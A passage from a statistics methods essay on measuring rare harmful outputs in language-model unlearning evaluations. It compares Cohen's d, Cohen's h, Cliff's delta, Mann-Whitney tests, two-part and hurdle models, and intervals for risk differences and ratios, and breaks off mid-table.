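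The largest d that unlearning can achieve therefore depends on the starting rate. If 5% of outputs are harmful at the start, removing all of them gives a d of 0.32, which is small by Cohen's labels. Complete removal counts as a small effect only if the starting rate is at least about 2%, a medium effect only if it is at least 11%, and a large effect only if it is at least 24%. Four of the five chat models in Angell and colleagues' greedy test started at 1.6% or less, so eliminating all the harm that test found in them would not reach even the threshold for a small effect.

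In the running example, unlearning reduces the harm rate from 5% to 0.4%, which gives a d of 0.29. On a service with a million similar queries a day, this reduction would mean about 4,000 harmful responses instead of 50,000, which few people would call a small improvement.

The labels attached to values of d, such as "small", are part of the problem. Lakens calls them arbitrary and gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, explains very little about any single event but may matter a great deal as events accumulate. *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, which uses the yes-or-no version of d given above, notes that there is no accepted threshold for a meaningful value.

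Even without the labels, d would still depend on the starting rate. Nadaf prevented misalignment from developing by blocking certain directions in the model's internal activations during the harmful training. The misalignment rate was 27.7% without the block and 0.0% with it, which gives a d of about 0.88. A method that eliminated all harm from a model with a 5% rate would score 0.32. Both methods would have succeeded completely, so the difference in d reflects only the starting rates.

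The pooled SD also depends on how many responses the evaluator draws from each model, because it gives more weight to the larger sample. Drawing more from the safer model is sensible, since its rate is harder to estimate, but ten times as many responses from the reference model would raise d from 0.31 to 0.68 even if both observed rates stayed the same. Averaging the two variances with equal weight avoids this.

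These are all standardised effect sizes for the same comparison, between harm rates of 5% and 0.1%:

| What the evaluator divides by | Effect size |
|---|---|
| SD of the starting model's responses | 0.22 |
| Pooled SD, 1,000 responses from each model | 0.31 |
| Pooled SD, 1,000 starting and 10,000 reference responses | 0.68 |
| SD of the reference model's responses | 1.55 |
| Pooled SD of run averages, 1,000 responses per run | 10 |
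| SD of the reference model's run averages | 49 |

People sometimes say that Cohen's d inflates the effect, which is true of the bottom rows. In the top rows, the same difference looks small enough to dismiss. In both cases, d depends at least as much on the denominator as on the harm rates.

### Cohen's h and trimmed means

Cohen also proposed an effect size for proportions, which avoids dividing by an SD:

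$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so chance variation in a transformed proportion is about the same size whatever the true rate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can control their own internal representations, reports Cohen's d for a continuous reading of the model's internal state and Cohen's h for proportions from yes-or-no self-reports.

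Cohen's h is better suited to rare events. It is defined when one rate is zero, cannot exceed about 3.14, and doesn't change when the evaluator draws more responses at the same observed rates. It is 0.39 for the starting model against the reference, and would be 0.45 if the reference model had produced no harmful responses.

Cohen's h is hard to interpret. A fall from 1% to 0% gives an h of 0.20, and so does a fall from 50% to 40%. The first fall eliminates the harmful responses, while the second leaves four-fifths of them but prevents ten times as many. It is hard to think of a decision for which the two would be equally good. A fall from 0.1% to zero gives an h of only 0.06, so even complete removal has a negligible effect size if the starting rate is low enough. The approximation behind the transformation is also poor when only one or two harmful responses are expected, so the evaluator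 still needs another method to judge uncertainty.

Another proposed fix is a trimmed d, which is less sensitive to extreme values. It discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, commonly 20% at each end, before calculating the means. It then divides the difference between the means by a winsorised SD, which is calculated after replacing the extreme values with the nearest remaining ones. The usual version also multiplies by a constant to make the result comparable with ordinary d. This method works well when a few extreme values would otherwise distort the result.

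In harm data, the extreme values are the harmful responses. The starting model in the running example produced 50 of them in 1,000. Trimming removes the 200 highest scores, including all 50, and leaves only zeros. The trimmed mean and winsorised SD are both zero. The same happens with the reference model, so the effect size is 0/0. This happens whenever fewer than 20% of the values in each group are above zero, even if the values are severity scores.

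When only one model produces harmful outputs more than 20% of the time, the calculation still gives a result, but it is misleading. In He and colleagues' study, gradient ascent cut the misalignment rate from 29.5% to 4.28%. Trimming 20% of the scores from each end would change those rates to 15.8% and zero. The comparison would then leave out the remaining harm, which an evaluator of unlearning most needs to know about.

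In *The Dice Roll Method*, a paper on how often chatbots mention particular brands, Żatuchin (2026) argues that d distorts effects in data like these, where counts cannot go below zero and their mean is low. Żatuchin and Nadaf both prefer Cliff's delta, which compares ranks and does not use the SD.

### Standardised or raw units

The usual argument for standardising is that studies measure things differently. Lakens gives the example of two studies, one using a 7-point scale and the other a 9-point scale. Dividing each result by its SD puts them in a common unit, which lets a meta-analysis combine them and helps researchers plan the size of a new study. Unlearning studies also use many incompatible scales.

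A good example of the practice is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which compares the effects of several interventions across models. It divides each effect by the spread of results from a control intervention in a random direction, separately for each model and measure. The control effects averaged close to zero in every model, but their spread varied between models, and the real effects tended to vary more in models where the control effects did. Dividing by the control's spread therefore removes a difference in scale that would otherwise obscure the comparison. This works because the random interventions directly measure background noise. With harm rates, however, the control's SD is determined by its rate, and it is near zero because the control is safe.

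Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, argues that effect sizes in raw units are better for most purposes. Standard deviations vary with the reliability of the measurement, the range of people or items in the sample, and the design of the study, so dividing an effect by them can create differences that are not real. In one of his examples, from research on attention, a distraction effect was 86 milliseconds in older adults and 53 in younger ones. Older adults' reaction times varied more, so their standardised effect was smaller, at 0.58 against 0.83. He cites an argument that this reversal contributed to a mistaken conclusion about ageing.

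Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, examined 197 studies of reading programmes for young children in low- and middle-income countries. A gain of one word per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SDs, depending on the study. Converting the results to SDs also changed which programmes looked most effective. Only 23% of the papers reported both raw and standardised effects.

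SDs vary between language models too. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) had models answer a personality questionnaire on a five-point scale. The typical SD for one trait was 0.201 for Claude in Korean and 0.397 for DeepSeek in Japanese, so the same raw gap would give a d about twice as large for Claude. The paper confirms its ranking of three models using raw differences, a sensible precaution for anyone who reports d.

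The case for raw units is even stronger for harm rates. Baguley notes that researchers rarely recommend standardised effect sizes for categorical outcomes, partly because some of their problems get worse. The University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?* quotes the American Psychological Association as usually preferring raw units when they are meaningful in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day. Harmful responses per thousand are at least as easy to understand. *Reporting Effect Sizes in Original Psychological Research* (Pek and Flora, 2018) also emphasises raw units, because people often misunderstand standardised ones, and adds that an effect size should directly answer the research question. For unlearning, that question is usually how much harm it removed and how much is left.

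Standardising would not make results comparable across unlearning studies, which is its main purpose. In a meta-analysis that combined d from several studies, methods tested on more harmful models would get higher values, as the 0.32 and 0.88 for complete removal illustrate. Where severity scales differ only in their range, Baguley mentions a simpler alternative that needs no SD, expressing each score as a percentage of the maximum possible. A drop of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a drop of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 both become ten percentage points.

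Raw units do not make all studies comparable, however, because harm rates still depend on how the evaluator measured them. In one of Nadaf's experiments, the same 700 responses gave a misalignment rate of 45.4% or 58.3%, depending on whether the calculation averaged over prompts or responses and whether it included questions close to the training topic. Choosing a different effect size cannot fix this, so Nadaf compares each rate only with a control measured in the same way.

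An evaluator should therefore report the two harm rates and the difference between them in percentage points. If a journal or meta-analysis also requires d, the evaluator should state which SD is in the denominator and whether it describes single responses or averages. Readers can use the published counts to calculate any other version of d that is based on single responses.

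## Rank-based measures and two-part analyses

Cliff's delta, which Żatuchin and Nadaf prefer to Cohen's d, depends only on which value in each pair is higher. The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses the same calculation. Researchers often use it instead of a t-test (the standard test for a difference between two means) when data are far from normal. Using ranks avoids the problem of a denominator close to zero, but it discards most of the information about how severe the harmful outputs are. The effect-size labels for Cliff's delta suit rare events even less well than those for Cohen's d.

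### From ranks to Cliff's delta

Suppose a judge scores the severity of five responses from each of two models. The starting model's scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the unlearned model's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The Mann-Whitney test replaces each score with its rank among all ten. The seven zeros occupy ranks 1 to 7, so each gets their average, 4. The scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 get ranks 8, 9 and 10.

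The starting model's ranks are 4, 4, 4, 8 and 10, which add up to 30. The lowest total that five values could have is 15, and subtracting it gives the test statistic $U$, which is also 15. In general, if the $n_1$ values in the first group have ranks that add up to $R_1$,

$$U=R_1-\frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}$$

Comparing every response in one group with every response in the other gives the same number. Of the 25 pairs, the starting model has the higher score in 9 and the lower score in 4, and the scores are tied in 12. Counting each higher score from the starting model as 1 and each tie as a half gives 15.

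Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives the probability of superiority, $A$, and Cliff's delta is a rescaled version of it:

$$A=\frac{U}{n_1n_2}=\frac{15}{25}=0.6,\qquad \delta=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{n_1n_2}=2A-1=0.2$$

Cliff's delta, also called the rank-biserial correlation, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to score higher. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, point out that researchers rarely report an effect size and interval with the Mann-Whitney test, and $A$ is a natural choice for the effect size.

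Some definitions of the probability of superiority leave out the half point for ties. This matters a great deal when most outputs score zero. For the starting model against the reference model in the running example, $A$ is 0.52 with the half points and 0.05 without them. The sign of delta also depends on which model comes first, so an evaluator should state the order, as Choi (2026) does in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*

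### Yes-or-no labels and the 0.147 threshold

With yes-or-no labels, the first model wins a pair only when its response is harmful and the other model's is harmless. If the harm rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\delta=p_1(1-p_2)-p_2(1-p_1)=p_1-p_2$$

Cliff's delta therefore equals the risk difference. In the running example, pairing every response from the starting model with every response from the reference model gives a million pairs. Only the starting model's response is harmful in 49,950 of them, only the reference model's is harmful in 950, and the other 949,100 are ties. Delta is 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

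The labels commonly attached to delta are misleading when harm is rare. Żatuchin uses a common set, in which a delta below 0.147 is negligible, one from 0.147 to 0.33 is small, one from 0.33 to 0.474 is medium, and anything higher is large. When unlearning removes all harm, delta equals the starting harm rate. Complete removal therefore counts as "negligible" if the starting rate is below 14.7%, and as "large" only if it is above 47.4%. In the running example, the fall from 5% to 0.4% gives a delta of 0.046, which is well inside the negligible range.

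The labels for Cliff's delta are even less suitable than Cohen's. Nadaf's complete prevention of misalignment has a "large" Cohen's d of 0.88 but a "small" Cliff's delta of 0.277.

Published thresholds also differ. Another set puts the boundaries at about 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43, the deltas that correspond to Cohen's d of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The figures 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 match the share of the two distributions' combined area that does not overlap, which Cohen calculated for the same values of d. Both sets assume normal distributions, so neither is a good guide to data that are mostly zeros.

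### Why the tie correction matters

To turn $U$ into a p-value, the evaluator needs to know how much it would vary by chance. The simplest formula assumes that no two values are equal. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* uses a version that allows for ties by calculating the variance from the observed ranks. With $N$ responses in total and $s_R$ as the SD of all their ranks,

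$$z=\frac{\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{N\,n_1n_2}}{s_R}$$

For the starting and reference models, the 1,949 harmless responses share an average rank of 975 and the 51 harmful ones share a rank of 1,975. The SD of these ranks is 158, because nearly all of them are the same. It would be 577 if all 2,000 responses had different ranks.

| Calculation | SD of the ranks | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
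| Ignoring ties | 577 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| Allowing for ties | 158 | 6.95 | about 4 in a trillion |

An evaluator who ignored the ties would find no statistically significant difference between 50 harmful responses and 1. The error grows as harm becomes rarer. For yes-or-no labels, ignoring ties multiplies z by about $\sqrt{3\bar p(1-\bar p)}$, where $\bar p$ is the harm rate across both models. That factor is 0.27 here, and it would be 0.05 at a combined rate of 0.1%. Statistical packages normally correct for ties automatically, so the error is mainly a risk in handwritten code and when calculating z from a published $U$.

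The ordinary test for comparing two proportions also gives a z of 6.95. With yes-or-no labels and the tie correction, the Mann-Whitney test is practically the same test, so ranking adds no information. Both tests treat the 1,000 responses as independent, so a z of 6.95 overstates the evidence when harmful responses cluster in a few prompts. If neither model produces any harmful responses, all the ranks are equal, $s_R$ is zero and z is undefined.

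### What the Mann-Whitney test tests

In the running example, the Mann-Whitney test finds an overwhelming difference between models even though every model has a median of zero. People often describe the test as a comparison of medians, but that is wrong for harm data. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives several other counterexamples, some from real data. Textbooks more often describe it as a test of whether two groups have the same distribution, but statisticians disagree about whether that is correct.

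Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, argue that the same calculation can test several pairs of null and alternative hypotheses, which they call "perspectives". Under a given perspective, a test is valid if it gives false alarms no more often than its significance level allows, and consistent if its probability of detecting a real difference approaches 1 as the sample grows. Healy (2026) reviews their results in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. The Mann-Whitney test is valid when the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, and consistent when the alternative is that $A$ differs from ½. It is not consistent against every difference in distributions, or even every difference in means.

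Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the textbook null hypothesis is wrong and that the test's real null is $A=½$. As evidence, he simulated two normal distributions with the same mean but very different SDs, 0.1 and 3. The estimates of $A$ still centred on 0.5 over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 values per group.

The simulation supports his point about what the test can detect, but it also shows why the ordinary test is not a reliable test of $A=½$. The estimates had an SD of 0.0155, while the standard formula, which assumes identical distributions, gives 0.0129. A test using that formula at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 10% of the time. Grendár therefore derives a different standard error, including a version for data with ties. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026) explains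 another option, the Brunner-Munzel test, which tests $A=½$ without assuming equal variances in the two groups.

This dispute matters for severity scores but not for yes-or-no labels. The harm rate determines the whole distribution of yes-or-no labels, so equal distributions, equal means and $A=½$ are equivalent. For severity scores, suppose 5% of one model's responses score 0.25, 4.76% of another's score 1.0, and all the rest score zero. The second model's mean severity is nearly four times the first's, but $A$ is ½ to within rounding. The Mann-Whitney and Brunner-Munzel tests would almost never detect this difference in means, however many responses the evaluator drew.

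A t-test compares the means directly and would detect it. But according to Healy's slides, the strongest guarantee for t-tests in large samples requires the variance to stay above some fixed minimum. The variance approaches zero as harmful responses become rarer, so a sample of 1,000 may not be "large" if only a handful of responses are harmful.

An evaluator who gives both models the same prompts may prefer a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Unlike the similarly named rank-sum test, it ranks the differences within pairs and assumes that they are symmetrical. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) simulated 100,000 samples at each of four sizes, from 5 to 5,000, with a true mean difference of zero. When the differences were asymmetrical, the t-test kept its false alarm rate at about 5%, but the signed-rank test's rate was much higher and rose with sample size. Differences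 in harm are usually asymmetrical when one model scores zero on almost everything, so the signed-rank test is a poor choice for an evaluator interested in mean severity.

### Fewer harmful outputs, but worse ones

In this second invented example, unlearning removes most of the harmful responses, but those that remain are much more severe.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses (of 1,000) | 50 | 20 |
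| Severity score of each | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Mean severity over all responses | 0.0125 | 0.020 |

Each of the 50 mild responses from before unlearning outranks the 980 harmless responses from after it, for 49,000 wins. Each of the 20 severe responses from after unlearning outranks all 1,000 responses from before, for 20,000 losses. Cliff's delta is the difference, 29,000, divided by the one million pairs, or 0.029, which indicates that harm fell. The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of about 0.0004. An evaluator could therefore report a highly significant reduction in harm even though mean severity rose by 60%.

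The rise in the mean is uncertain, since a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.11. The data clearly show that harmful responses became rarer and more severe, and a single number cannot describe both changes.

Cliff's delta misses the second change because nearly all the comparisons are with zeros. A severe response scores higher in 1,000 comparisons and a mild one in 980, so delta effectively counts a severe response as only 2% worse than a mild one. Delta would be the same if the 20 responses had scored 0.26 instead of 1.0.

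There is still a good argument for using ranks, because severity scores may not be real measurements. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) tests whether unlearning stops a model from imitating the style of literary works, partly by having a judge model place similarities in one of five verbal categories. These categories have an order, but we don't know whether the steps between them are equal. Healy's slides describe the perspective based on $A$ as especially appropriate for such ordered data.

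In the example, mean severity rises only if a severe response is more than 2.5 times as bad as a mild one. The scores of 0.25 and 1.0 make it four times as bad, which someone could reasonably dispute. Cliff's delta also involves a judgement about severity, because it amounts to treating a severe response as 1.02 times as bad as a mild one. If the evaluator doesn't trust the spacing of the scores, it is better to report the number of responses in each category.

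### Cliff's delta in an auditing protocol

In a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, Żatuchin makes the case for using Cliff's delta on zero-inflated counts. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, stays between −1 and 1, and resists distortion by skewed data and extreme values. The protocol therefore makes it the primary effect size, with a bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the data. (It also reports a trimmed d, which is undefined for most harm data.)

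These are real advantages over Cohen's d, but resistance to extreme values also has disadvantages when the extreme values are the harmful outputs. The protocol also provides little direct evidence about how Cliff's delta performs when nearly every value is zero. Its main power simulation assumes an average of ten brands per answer, with a spread that would make only about 1.4% of the counts zero. In a reanalysis of gift recommendations, one of the three models named about 12 brands per answer and the other two named almost none, but Żatuchin reports the comparison between male and female recipients only for the model that named about 12.

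The simulations do show that small samples can miss large effects. With five answers per condition from one model and one prompt, the Mann-Whitney test detected a "large" delta of 0.474 only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 answers. Deltas in harm data are often a tenth of that size and require far more answers. Żatuchin also withdrew several results from the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data, and discloses that a company with ties to the research sells a product based on the protocol.

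### Two-part tests

The alternative is to analyse how often harm occurs separately from how severe it is. *Is it even rainier in North Vancouver?* (2017) explains the idea with daily rainfall, which can be split into whether it rained and, if so, how much.

The statistician Peter Lachenbruch combined the two answers in a single test. Wagner, Robertson and Harris (2011), in *Application of Two-Part Statistics for Comparison of Sequence Variant Counts*, use a version that works as follows:

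1. Compare the shares of non-zero values with the usual test for two proportions, which gives $Z$.
2. Compare the non-zero values alone with the Mann-Whitney test, which gives $W$.
3. Add the squares:

$$X^2=Z^2+W^2$$

If the two groups have the same share of zeros and the same distribution of non-zero values, $X^2$ will exceed 5.99 about 5% of the time in large samples. In the example where harm became rarer but more severe, $Z$ is 3.65 and $W$ is 8.31, so $X^2$ is about 82, which is very strong evidence that the models differ. But squaring removes the signs, so harm that became both rarer and less severe could give the same value, and the evaluator has to report $Z$ and $W$ with their signs.

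Wagner and colleagues applied the two-part test to bacteria in two sets of samples, where many species were absent from most samples. One species, *Veillonella dispar*, was present more often in healthy people than in patients with cystic fibrosis, but in smaller amounts when it was present. These differences partly cancelled out in the mean, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.50, compared with 0.07 for the Mann-Whitney test and 0.02 for the two-part test. The example illustrates cancellation well, but it doesn't establish that the two-part test is generally better, because Wagner and colleagues chose their six examples to show how the methods differ, and nobody knows which of the differences were real.

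The two-part test has the greatest advantage when frequency and severity move in opposite directions. When both fall, as intended after unlearning, it can have less power than a simpler test. If the unlearned model produces no harmful responses, there are no severities to compare, and Wagner and colleagues set $W$ to zero. The threshold for $X^2$ stays at 5.99, which still allows for two comparisons, so $Z$ has to exceed 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96.

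A test based on only a few harmful responses can reveal little about differences in severity. Wagner and colleagues recommend the normal approximation for $W$ only when each group has more than ten non-zero values, and suggest a permutation test for small samples. A permutation test randomly reassigns the responses to the models to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. In the running example, the unlearned model has four harmful responses and the reference model has one. Even if the reference model's response were the most severe of the five, that would happen by chance one time in five, so a two-sided test of severity cannot give a p-value below 0.4.

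### Why harmful outputs are not a fair comparison group

The second part of a two-part test compares severity only among harmful responses, and unlearning affects which responses those are. Suppose 30 of a starting model's 1,000 responses are mildly harmful and score 0.25, 20 are severely harmful and score 1.0, and the rest score 0. Unlearning makes the mild responses harmless and leaves the severe ones unchanged. The mean score among harmful responses rises from 0.55 to 1.0, although no response got worse. The mean over all responses falls from 0.0275 to 0.020.

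The mean severity among harmful responses can also fall when the model gets worse. If a model starts with 20 severe responses and a failed attempt at unlearning adds 80 mild ones, this mean falls from 1.0 to 0.4, even though mean severity over all responses doubles.

*Chop-lump Tests for Vaccine Trials* (Follmann, Fay and Proschan, 2007) describes the same problem in medicine. Random assignment makes the full vaccine and placebo groups comparable, but the infected people in each group may not be, because the vaccine may have influenced who became infected. If the vaccine's only effect were to cause some extra mild infections, comparing severity among the infected would make it look beneficial.

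Follmann and colleagues divide the participants into those who would become infected with or without the vaccine, those who would not become infected in either case, those whom the vaccine protects and those whom it harms. A fair comparison of severity would use only the first group, but researchers cannot identify its members because each person receives either the vaccine or the placebo, not both.

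An evaluator of language models is in a better position, because both models can answer the same prompts. In the running example, two prompts draw harmful responses both before and after unlearning, so the evaluator can compare severity on those prompts. This removes much of the problem, although two prompts are very few and five responses to a prompt don't fully show how a model behaves on it. The evaluator should also report mean severity over all responses, which avoids selecting responses by whether they were harmful.

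### Removing zeros from both groups

Follmann and colleagues discard zeros from both groups, removing the same proportion of each group, until one group has no zeros left. They then compare the remaining responses. In the example of failed unlearning, this leaves 100 responses from each model. The starting model has 20 severe responses and 80 zeros, while the unlearned model has 20 severe and 80 mild responses. The unlearned model now correctly ranks as worse. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which must repeat the whole procedure, including the removal of zeros, for each random reassignment.

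Hallstrom proposed a similar truncated Wilcoxon test in 2010 for two groups of equal size. Wang, Chen and Li (2021), in *Truncated Rank-Based Tests for Two-Part Models with Excessive Zeros*, extended it to groups of different sizes and derived a formula for its efficiency relative to the ordinary test. The truncated test was more efficient in almost all the settings they examined, but those settings had far more non-zero values than most harm data.

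At low harm rates, their formula favors the truncated test in some cases and the ordinary test in others. If two models each produce harm 5% of the time but differ in severity, the ordinary test would need roughly 300 times as many responses as the truncated test to be equally sensitive, because removing the zeros takes away most of the noise. If severity is the same and the harm rates differ slightly, the truncated test needs about a third more responses than the ordinary one. Truncation has no benefit with yes-or-no labels, because the evaluator can compare the two counts directly.

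Truncation also does not resolve conflicts between changes in frequency and severity. In the example where harm became rarer but more severe, Wang and colleagues' approximation gives a p-value of about 0.13, compared with 0.0004 for the ordinary test. The two changes partly cancel out, so the truncated test shows no clear difference even though the models differ in both. Wang and colleagues consider such conflicts very unlikely in studies of bacteria. Such conflicts are more plausible for language models, where training may mostly remove borderline answers, as consistency training did.

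### Hurdle and zero-inflated models

A test only indicates whether two models differ. A hurdle model also estimates by how much, separately for frequency and severity. Its first part models the probability $\pi$ that a response is harmful, usually with logistic regression. Its second part models the scores of harmful responses, which have mean $\mu$. Mean severity over all responses is then

$$\text{mean severity}=\pi\mu$$

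In the example, $\pi$ falls from 0.05 to 0.02, a ratio of 0.4, and $\mu$ rises from 0.25 to 1.0, a ratio of 4. The product of these ratios is 1.6, which matches the 60% rise in mean severity. The evaluator can add prompt topic or other predictors to either part. The selection problem still applies to $\mu$, though not to the product, so a rise in $\mu$ does not show that any particular response got worse.

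Zero-inflated models look similar but make a stronger claim about where zeros come from. They assume that some zeros are certain, because harm is impossible in those cases, and that others are a matter of chance. They usually describe counts, such as the number of harmful responses among the $m$ that the evaluator draws for each prompt. If a share $v$ of prompts are vulnerable and each response to a vulnerable prompt has probability $q$ of being harmful, the probability that a prompt yields no harmful response is

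$$P(0)=(1-v)+v(1-q)^m$$

A hurdle model for the same counts would put all the zeros in one group and would not try to explain them.

Fitting the zero-inflated model to the starting model in the running example gives a $v$ of about 9.2% and a $q$ of about 54%, so about 18 of the 200 prompts are vulnerable, and each produces harm roughly half the time. This describes well how the harm clusters, but it also implies that the other 182 prompts are completely safe, and there is very little evidence for that. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful response, the evaluator would expect only about 0.9 harmful responses from their 910 attempts. Angell and colleagues' results from repeated sampling also make complete safety doubtful.

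The model gives misleading estimates when harmful responses are very rare. The reference model produced one harmful response, and the best fit makes every prompt vulnerable, with a $q$ of 0.1%. Taken literally, the fits would mean that the starting model is completely safe on over 90% of prompts while the reference model is safe on none. This difference arises only because a single harmful response cannot show clustering. Hurdle models have a similar limit, because one value is not enough to estimate a distribution of severity. When a model produces only a few harmful responses, an evaluator learns more from listing each one with its prompt and score than from fitting a distribution to them.

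## Comparing two small harm rates

If an unlearning experiment mainly measures a harm rate, its result is two counts of harmful responses, one for each model. In the running example, the starting model gave 50 harmful responses out of 1,000 and the unlearned model gave 4. When harm is rare, different ways of expressing this change can leave readers with very different impressions.

### Differences, ratios and odds

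If $p_1$ is the harm rate before unlearning and $p_2$ the rate after it, the usual measures are

$$\text{risk difference}=p_1-p_2,\qquad \text{risk ratio}=\frac{p_2}{p_1},\qquad \text{percentage reduction}=100\left(1-\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)$$

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}$$

| Measure | 50 against 4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 4.6 percentage points | How many harmful responses does unlearning prevent per 100 responses? |
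| Risk ratio | 0.08 | What share of the harm is left? |
| Percentage reduction | 92% | What share of the harm is gone? |
| Odds ratio | 0.076 | By what factor did the odds of harm change? |

A relative measure doesn't show the initial harm rate. A method that cuts a harm rate from 0.1% to 0.008% also achieves a 92% reduction, but over a million queries it prevents 920 harmful responses, compared with 46,000 in the running example. The risk difference doesn't show what share of the harm remains, since a drop of 4.6 points would leave most of it in place if the initial rate were 50%.

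The reciprocal of the risk difference, which medical researchers call the number needed to treat, is sometimes easier to picture. Here it is about 22, so unlearning prevents about one harmful response for every 22 responses the model gives.

The risk ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) gives the example of a drug trial in which 97% of treated patients and 16% of untreated patients cleared a parasite from their blood. Treated patients were 6 times as likely as untreated patients to be cured, but untreated patients were 29 times as likely as treated patients to remain infected. In the running example, the share of harmless responses rose from 95% to 99.6%, a ratio of only 1.05. Counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones changes only the sign of the risk difference and inverts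 the odds ratio.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When both rates are small, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, as in the table, but at higher rates the two diverge. In a study by He and colleagues, gradient ascent cut the misalignment rate from 29.5% to 4.28%. The risk ratio is 0.145 and the odds ratio is 0.107, so someone who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would report an 89% reduction instead of 85%. Odds ratios are used mainly because logistic regression produces them and some exact methods work only with them.

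### How much the counts establish

The simplest interval for a risk ratio works on the logarithmic scale. If the models gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ harmful responses out of $n_1$ and $n_2$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1{x_1}+\frac1{x_2}-\frac1{n_1}-\frac1{n_2}}\right)$$

For counts of 50 and 4, the square root is 0.52 and the interval runs from 0.029 to 0.22, a reduction of 78% to 97%. This calculation treats the responses as independent, so clustering makes the true uncertainty larger.

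Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count. Under the square root, the unlearned model's 4 harmful responses contribute 0.25 and the starting model's 50 contribute 0.02. Even if the evaluator knew the starting rate exactly, the interval would still run from 79% to 97%. Extra responses from the unlearned model therefore narrow the interval much more than extra responses from the starting model.

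The unlearned model gave 4 harmful responses and the reference gave 1, so the risk ratio is 4, with an interval from 0.45 to 36. The unlearned model's harm rate could be less than half the reference's or many times higher. With an interval this wide, reporting that unlearning left the model "four times as harmful as the reference" would be arithmetically correct but almost meaningless.

The risk difference for the same two counts is more informative. It is 0.3 percentage points, with a suitable 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Again assuming independence, we can be fairly confident that the unlearned model produces at most nine more harmful responses per thousand than the reference, even though we know very little about the ratio.

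### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval for a risk difference, called the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If neither model gives a harmful response, the Wald interval for the difference has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated that in small samples the 95% Wald interval usually contains the true difference only 92% to 94% of the time, and less often when the rates are below 5%.

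They prefer Newcombe's interval for samples of more than about 30. The evaluator first calculates a Wilson interval for each model's harm rate:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}},\qquad z=1.96$$

This gives 0.16% to 1.02% for the unlearned model and 0.02% to 0.56% for the reference. Unlike the Wald interval, it is lopsided, extending further above the observed rate than below it. If the two Wilson intervals run from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$, Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from

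$$(p_1-p_2)-\sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-p_2)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad(p_1-p_2)+\sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2+(p_2-l_2)^2}$$

The Miettinen–Nurminen interval works differently. For each possible true difference, software finds the pair of harm rates with that difference that best fits the data, and uses those rates to calculate the standard error. The interval contains every difference that a test with this standard error would not reject. These are the results in percentage points:

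| Comparison | Wald | Newcombe | Miettinen–Nurminen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting minus unlearned (50 against 4) | 3.2 to 6.0 | 3.3 to 6.2 | 3.3 to 6.2 |
| Unlearned minus reference (4 against 1) | −0.14 to 0.74 | −0.22 to 0.93 | −0.20 to 0.94 |

With 50 against 4, the choice of interval hardly matters. With 4 against 1, the Wald interval is about a quarter narrower than the others and understates how much worse the unlearned model could be. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* compared these kinds of intervals on published antibiotic trials. The Miettinen–Nurminen interval was the most conservative in 65% of cases, but its typical width was 13.6 points, close to Wald's 13.0. The number of trials that showed the new drug to be acceptably close to the old one fell only from 170 to 165 out of 216. An evaluator can use either of the better methods.

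For risk ratios, the choice has larger consequences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the Koopman interval, which applies the same idea of inverting a test to the ratio. These are several 95% intervals for 4 against 1:

| Method | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
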